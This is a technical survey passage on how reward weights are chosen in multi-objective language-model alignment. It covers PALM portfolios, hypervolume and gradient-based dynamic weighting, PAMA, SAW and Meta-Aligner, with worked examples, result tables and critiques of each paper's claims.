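When the weights depend on the prompt, a policy that maximizes the weighted sum for each prompt may not be Pareto optimal for the rewards averaged over all prompts. Suppose one prompt has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and offers responses with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 3), while another has the weights reversed and offers (3, 0) and (0, 1). The weighted sums favor (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average (0.5, 0.5), although the other two responses average (1.5, 1.5). If the weights correctly describe how much each reward matters for each prompt, the favored responses are still the right choices, and average rewards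 are the wrong way to judge the policy.

### A few models for many users

A developer who serves users with different priorities can also train a small set of models and let each user have the one that suits them best. Kim and colleagues call such a set a portfolio in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*. For every choice of weights, it must contain a model whose score is at least

(1 − ε) × (best possible score for those weights) − δ

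The score is the weighted reward minus any penalty for diverging from the reference model, so the guarantee covers users with linear preferences over average rewards. In the two-state example, the better of B and C scores within 6% of the best possible at every weight. The gap is largest when all the weight is on the second objective, where B scores 8 and A would score 8.5.

The algorithm, PALM, first lays out a grid of weights, spaced more finely where the weights are small. It then trains a model only where the existing ones might not be good enough. It checks this with upper bounds on the best possible score, one of which is the straight-line bound also used in optimistic linear support. Finally, it removes models that the rest of the portfolio makes unnecessary.

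The theorem has two settings, μ and α, which control the accuracy. With d rewards, it guarantees that ε is at most 2μ and that the portfolio contains at most

d × (2 + (6/μ) log(1/α))^(d − 1)

models. For μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this allows 556 models with two rewards and more than 230,000 with three, so it says little about how many a developer will need. The experiments needed far fewer. The table shows the largest portfolio for each task.

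| Task | Rewards | Weights in the grid | Models obtained | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Chat assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer (helpful answers) | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

For the safety and chat tasks, "models" are settings of multi-objective decoding, so a new one needs no training. On HelpSteer, Kim and colleagues report that PALM avoided 99.92% of the runs that the full grid would require. Training all 14,911 models in that grid would be impractical, so it is more useful to compare PALM with portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights. PALM generally had a smaller worst-case loss, but it trained about twice as many models as it kept, while the simpler methods trained only the ones they kept. The extra runs don't explain the whole advantage, because replacing only PALM's grid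 with an evenly spaced one generally gave worse results with a similar number of runs.

For the HelpSteer portfolios, the researchers picked four of ArmoRM's 19 attributes because those four overlapped little. When they tested the same portfolios on weights for all 19, the worst-case loss grew only moderately.

Evenly spaced weights can be wasteful because different settings may produce nearly the same answer. In the safety task, a portfolio of three with evenly spaced weights included (0.5, 0.5), but when asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model answered almost the same way with those weights as with (0, 1). PALM instead chose weights of about (0.70, 0.30), which produced an answer unlike those at either extreme.

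A percentage guarantee depends on where the zero of the reward scores is set, which is arbitrary. If both rewards in the two-state example were 100 points higher, A alone would be within 8% of the best score at every weight, but a user who cares only about the first objective would still lose 8.5 points by getting A instead of C. The guarantee also assumes that the reward models' scores are correct, and it compares each model with what the developer's own training procedure can achieve.

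### Changing the weights during training

A common argument for changing the weights during training is that models learn some objectives faster than others. Once a model earns a reward almost every time, it can learn little more from that reward, so the weight might be more useful on other rewards.

The idealized training that Lu and Jiang analyze gives a useful baseline for such methods. If the weights change from step to step, the policy after t steps of size η is

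π_t(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(η (w⁽¹⁾ + w⁽²⁾ + … + w⁽ᵗ⁾) · r(y))

where π₀ is the starting policy and w⁽¹⁾ to w⁽ᵗ⁾ are the weights at each step. Only the sum of the weights matters. Training with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the first half and 0.2 and 0.8 for the second leads to the same policy as equal weights throughout.

Under ideal conditions, a schedule of weights can't reach any result that fixed weights can't. But real training samples a limited number of responses and updates a network that shares parameters across prompts, so the order in which the weights are applied may matter. The natural control is a run with fixed weights equal to the schedule's average. If the schedule does better than this control, changing the weights during training helped. Beating only a run that weights all rewards equally doesn't show this, because the developer may just have found a better trade-off.

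### The hypervolume method

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu and colleagues propose two methods, one for developers who know their priorities and one for those who don't. The first rewards training for expanding the Pareto front. After every update, the program tests the model on validation problems and calculates ΔHV, the amount by which the new result increases the hypervolume of the best results so far. In the next step, it multiplies the weighted reward of every response by

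0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV)

This factor is 0.5 if the last update brought no progress and approaches 2 if it brought a lot.

The factor multiplies the whole sum, so it changes how strongly the model responds to the rewards as a whole, much like a learning rate that goes up after a successful step. The ratios between the weights stay the same, so the method doesn't shift effort from one objective to another, although the paper presents it as a form of dynamic reward weighting.

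With GRPO, even this effect may disappear, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor, just as it cancels a weight when only one reward varies. The cancellation is exact except for the tiny constant that programs often add to avoid dividing by zero. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) also note in *SAW* that GRPO's normalization cancels any constant scaling. The factor would still have an effect in a version of GRPO without the division, or if the program subtracted a KL penalty from the reward after applying the factor. The 2025 paper doesn't specify whether its GRPO runs divided by the standard deviation, so the cancellation is likely but not certain.

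The table compares the earlier fixed-weight results for Qwen3-8B with those of the hypervolume method, both using GRPO. Each entry gives accuracy, tokens per response and clarity.

| Weights on accuracy, conciseness, clarity | Fixed weights | Hypervolume method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.832 / 701 / 0.962 | 0.850 / 619 / 0.970 |
| 0.334, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.832 / 687 / 0.935 | 0.825 / 683 / 0.955 |
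| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 | 0.840 / 731 / 0.967 |

The hypervolume method was better on all three measures in the first row, and its results were mixed in the other two rows. If the factor did cancel, these differences show how much two runs of the same method can vary.

The factor doesn't cancel in REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method that uses the rewards without dividing by their spread. The hypervolume method was better there on all three measures for two of the three sets of weights. But REINFORCE runs varied so much that the researchers repeated each one three times and reported the one that converged fastest. The hypervolume method didn't save time. In training that took more than 60 steps, it reached its best results 2.5 steps sooner than fixed weights with GRPO and 1.7 steps later with REINFORCE.

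### Weights from gradients

The second method of Lu and colleagues does change the balance between objectives. For each objective i, the program computes the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which the parameters should move to raise that objective fastest. It then calculates an influence score

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

multiplies the objective's weight by exp(ηIᵢ/μ), where η is a learning rate and μ limits how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

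Suppose two objectives have gradients of (2, 0) and (0, 1). The sum is (2, 1), so the influence scores are 4 and 1. If η/μ is 0.1, equal weights become about 0.57 and 0.43. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points the same way as the others. If the second gradient were (−1, 0), it would conflict with the first, so the second objective would have an influence score of −1 and lose weight.

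The researchers intend this method for cases where nobody has stated any preferences, but the method still includes a preference among the rewards. They derive the rule by finding the weights that would most increase the unweighted sum of all the objectives after the next update. That sum gives each reward a weight of 1 in its existing units, so doubling the scale of the first reward in the first example would raise its influence score from 4 to 16.

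During training, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight shifted to accuracy. With GRPO, the method reached an accuracy of 0.836 and a clarity of 0.980 with 650 tokens per response. The three fixed-weight models in the same experiment had similar accuracy but used 831 to 861 tokens.

The gradient method's advantage over fixed weights looks smaller when compared with the hypervolume experiment, which used the same model and problems. In that experiment, fixed weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 gave 0.837, 650 and 0.970, practically the same result as the gradient method. The two experiments differed in settings such as the learning-rate schedule and PPO-style clipping, which the researchers effectively switched off for the gradient method and its baselines. Changing the settings while keeping the same fixed weights made responses 130 to 192 tokens longer.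 The gradient method may therefore have compensated for poor settings rather than achieved results that fixed weights can't.

### PAMA

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, which avoids computing a separate gradient for every objective because doing so takes a lot of computing power. PAMA starts from an established approach that chooses the weights to make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the shortest combined gradient isn't zero, moving along it improves every objective. If it is zero, the model is at a Pareto stationary point, where no small step improves all the objectives at once.

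PAMA replaces the gradients with advantages, which are single numbers. It looks for nonnegative weights c₁ to cₙ that sum to 1 and minimize

(c₁A₁ + … + cₙAₙ)²

where Aᵢ is the advantage on objective i. PAMA also sets all negative advantages to zero, which the researchers say makes training more stable. The solution then needs no search, because the best combination is simply the smallest advantage. With advantages of 2 and 0.5, all the weight goes to the second objective. With 2 and 0, the combination is 0 and the model learns nothing from the first objective's success.

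He and Maghsudi calculate that, for ten objectives and ten billion parameters, choosing the weights this way takes about ten operations instead of a trillion. This count excludes the gradient for the parameters, which training still has to compute.

The PAMA paper proves that the method converges to a Pareto stationary point, which it describes as a point where no objective can improve without making another worse. Pareto stationarity is a weaker condition than that, because its definition allows weights of zero. If the first objective is already at its maximum, putting all the weight on it makes the combined gradient zero, even if the second objective could still improve without making the first worse.

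On GPT-2 with 125 million parameters, PAMA did better than a fixed weighted sum at writing film reviews that were both positive and long, over eight runs. In the math experiments of Lu and colleagues, it did very badly, with an accuracy of about 0.36 and around 1,936 tokens per response, close to the 2,048-token limit. The original code wasn't public, so they wrote their own version, which may have caused the failure. Another possible reason is that, under PAMA's formula, a correct answer that is no shorter than average contributes nothing.

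### SAW

He and colleagues use simple statistics instead of gradients. SAW sets each reward's weight in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the reward in the current batch divided by its mean. If a share p of the responses earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, this is

√(p(1 − p)) / p = √((1 − p)/p)

which is 4.4 when 5% of responses earn the reward, 1 at 50% and 0.23 at 95%. Multiplying this by the standard deviation gives the reward's effective weight under GRPO, which is 1 − p. Under SAW, a reward's influence is therefore proportional to the share of responses that still fail to earn it.

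Giving an objective less influence as its failures become rarer makes sense if the last failures are noise, as He and colleagues assume. But it is risky for an objective such as safety, where rare failures can matter most. If 95% of responses are safe and 40% are short enough, brevity gets 12 times as much influence as safety, because 60% of responses fail on brevity and only 5% fail on safety.

SAW can include the developer's priorities as a second set of fixed weights, which it multiplies by its own. Each of the two jobs then has its own weights, but the optimizer uses only the product. In this example, if the developer makes safety three times as important as brevity, brevity still has four times as much influence as safety.

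Adding a constant to every score also changes a reward's coefficient of variation. A reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a coefficient of 1. Adding 9 to every score lowers the coefficient to 0.1 without changing which responses are better. He et al. acknowledge this limitation.

They compared SAW with Lu and colleagues' gradient method on software tool calling, using one reward for format and one for correctness. The accuracy figures come from a newer version of the Berkeley leaderboard than NVIDIA used in its GDPO experiments.

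| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 3B model | Seconds per step, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% | 119 |
| GRPO with gradient method | 33.41% | 35.60% | 344 |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 122 |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% | 124 |
| GDPO with gradient method | 33.93% | 36.43% | 357 |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 125 |

SAW had the highest accuracy in every group and added less than 3% to the training time, while the gradient method nearly tripled it on the larger model. But SAW's accuracy gains over GRPO and GDPO ranged from 0.08 to 1.04 percentage points. The figures average four evaluation runs, which doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. On summarizing Reddit posts, SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same language model scored the summaries in training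 and in the test. Both tasks had only two rewards.

### Meta-Aligner

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the language model together with a network that chooses the reward weights. The network reads the prompt and proposes weights, which the language model takes as input. The method keeps the highest-scoring 70% of the model's responses and trains the model to make them more likely. It then adjusts the network so that the proposed weights also make those responses more likely, while keeping the weights fairly close to ones computed from the reward scores.

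The researchers see it as an advantage that the network learns weights the model can easily use. The network can therefore also do well by producing weights that describe the response the model would have given anyway. This may make training steadier, but the weights then reflect little of what the user needs. After training, users can still enter their own weights.

Meta-Aligner mostly had better trade-off curves than three other methods, including rewarded soups, on chat prompts with Qwen3-4B. On summaries with Qwen3-0.6B, it did about as well as rewarded soups for one pair of rewards. Unlike rewarded soups, it needs only one training run.

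In an ablation test that changed only how the weights were chosen, the paper's researchers took them directly from normalized reward scores and got worse results than with random weights. Preference Orchestrator, which shares three authors with the paper, derives its training targets in the same way. The weights play a different role in the two methods, but the result supports the doubt about whether a response's scores reveal what mattered to the people who preferred it.

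### Who sets the weights

In research, the person who runs the experiment usually sets the weights, and often makes them equal. Roijers and colleagues list several reinforcement-learning studies that used equal weights, going back to 1997, and the language-model experiments with SAW and Preference Orchestrator use them as a baseline. Even with equal weights, whoever chose the scales of the rewards decides how much each reward counts. Annotators decide this when the weights are fitted, and whoever wrote the formula decides it when a steering rule sets them.

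Some developers publish their numbers, as Mistral did for Magistral and Meta for Llama 2. An outsider can't tell from a coefficient alone how much an objective counted. They would also need to know how much the scores varied, how they were normalized in training, how strong the KL penalty was and which prompts the developer used.

Developers may not know what they want until they see the results. Kim and colleagues point out that developers may have to train and test models with several combinations of weights before choosing. They suggest presenting a portfolio as a menu that shows each model's average rewards and some sample responses. People can then compare the models' behavior, and keeping the menu small limits how much human review and testing with hostile prompts is needed. The menu can also serve as a set of presets for users.

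Letting users choose from a menu of models works best when they bear the consequences themselves, as with the length or tone of an answer. It works less well for harmlessness, because the people who could be harmed may not be the ones choosing. A developer can allow for this by restricting the range of weights before building the menu, or by enforcing a safety limit on every model in it. Either way, the developer decides how much safety users can trade away, and users choose within that limit.

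Better optimization doesn't remove the need for such decisions. When Lu and colleagues tried their methods on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and changing the weights during training helped little. They leave for future work the question of which objective should have priority when a conflict can't be resolved. An algorithm can measure how much accuracy is lost for each token saved, but someone has to decide whether the shorter answers are worth the loss.
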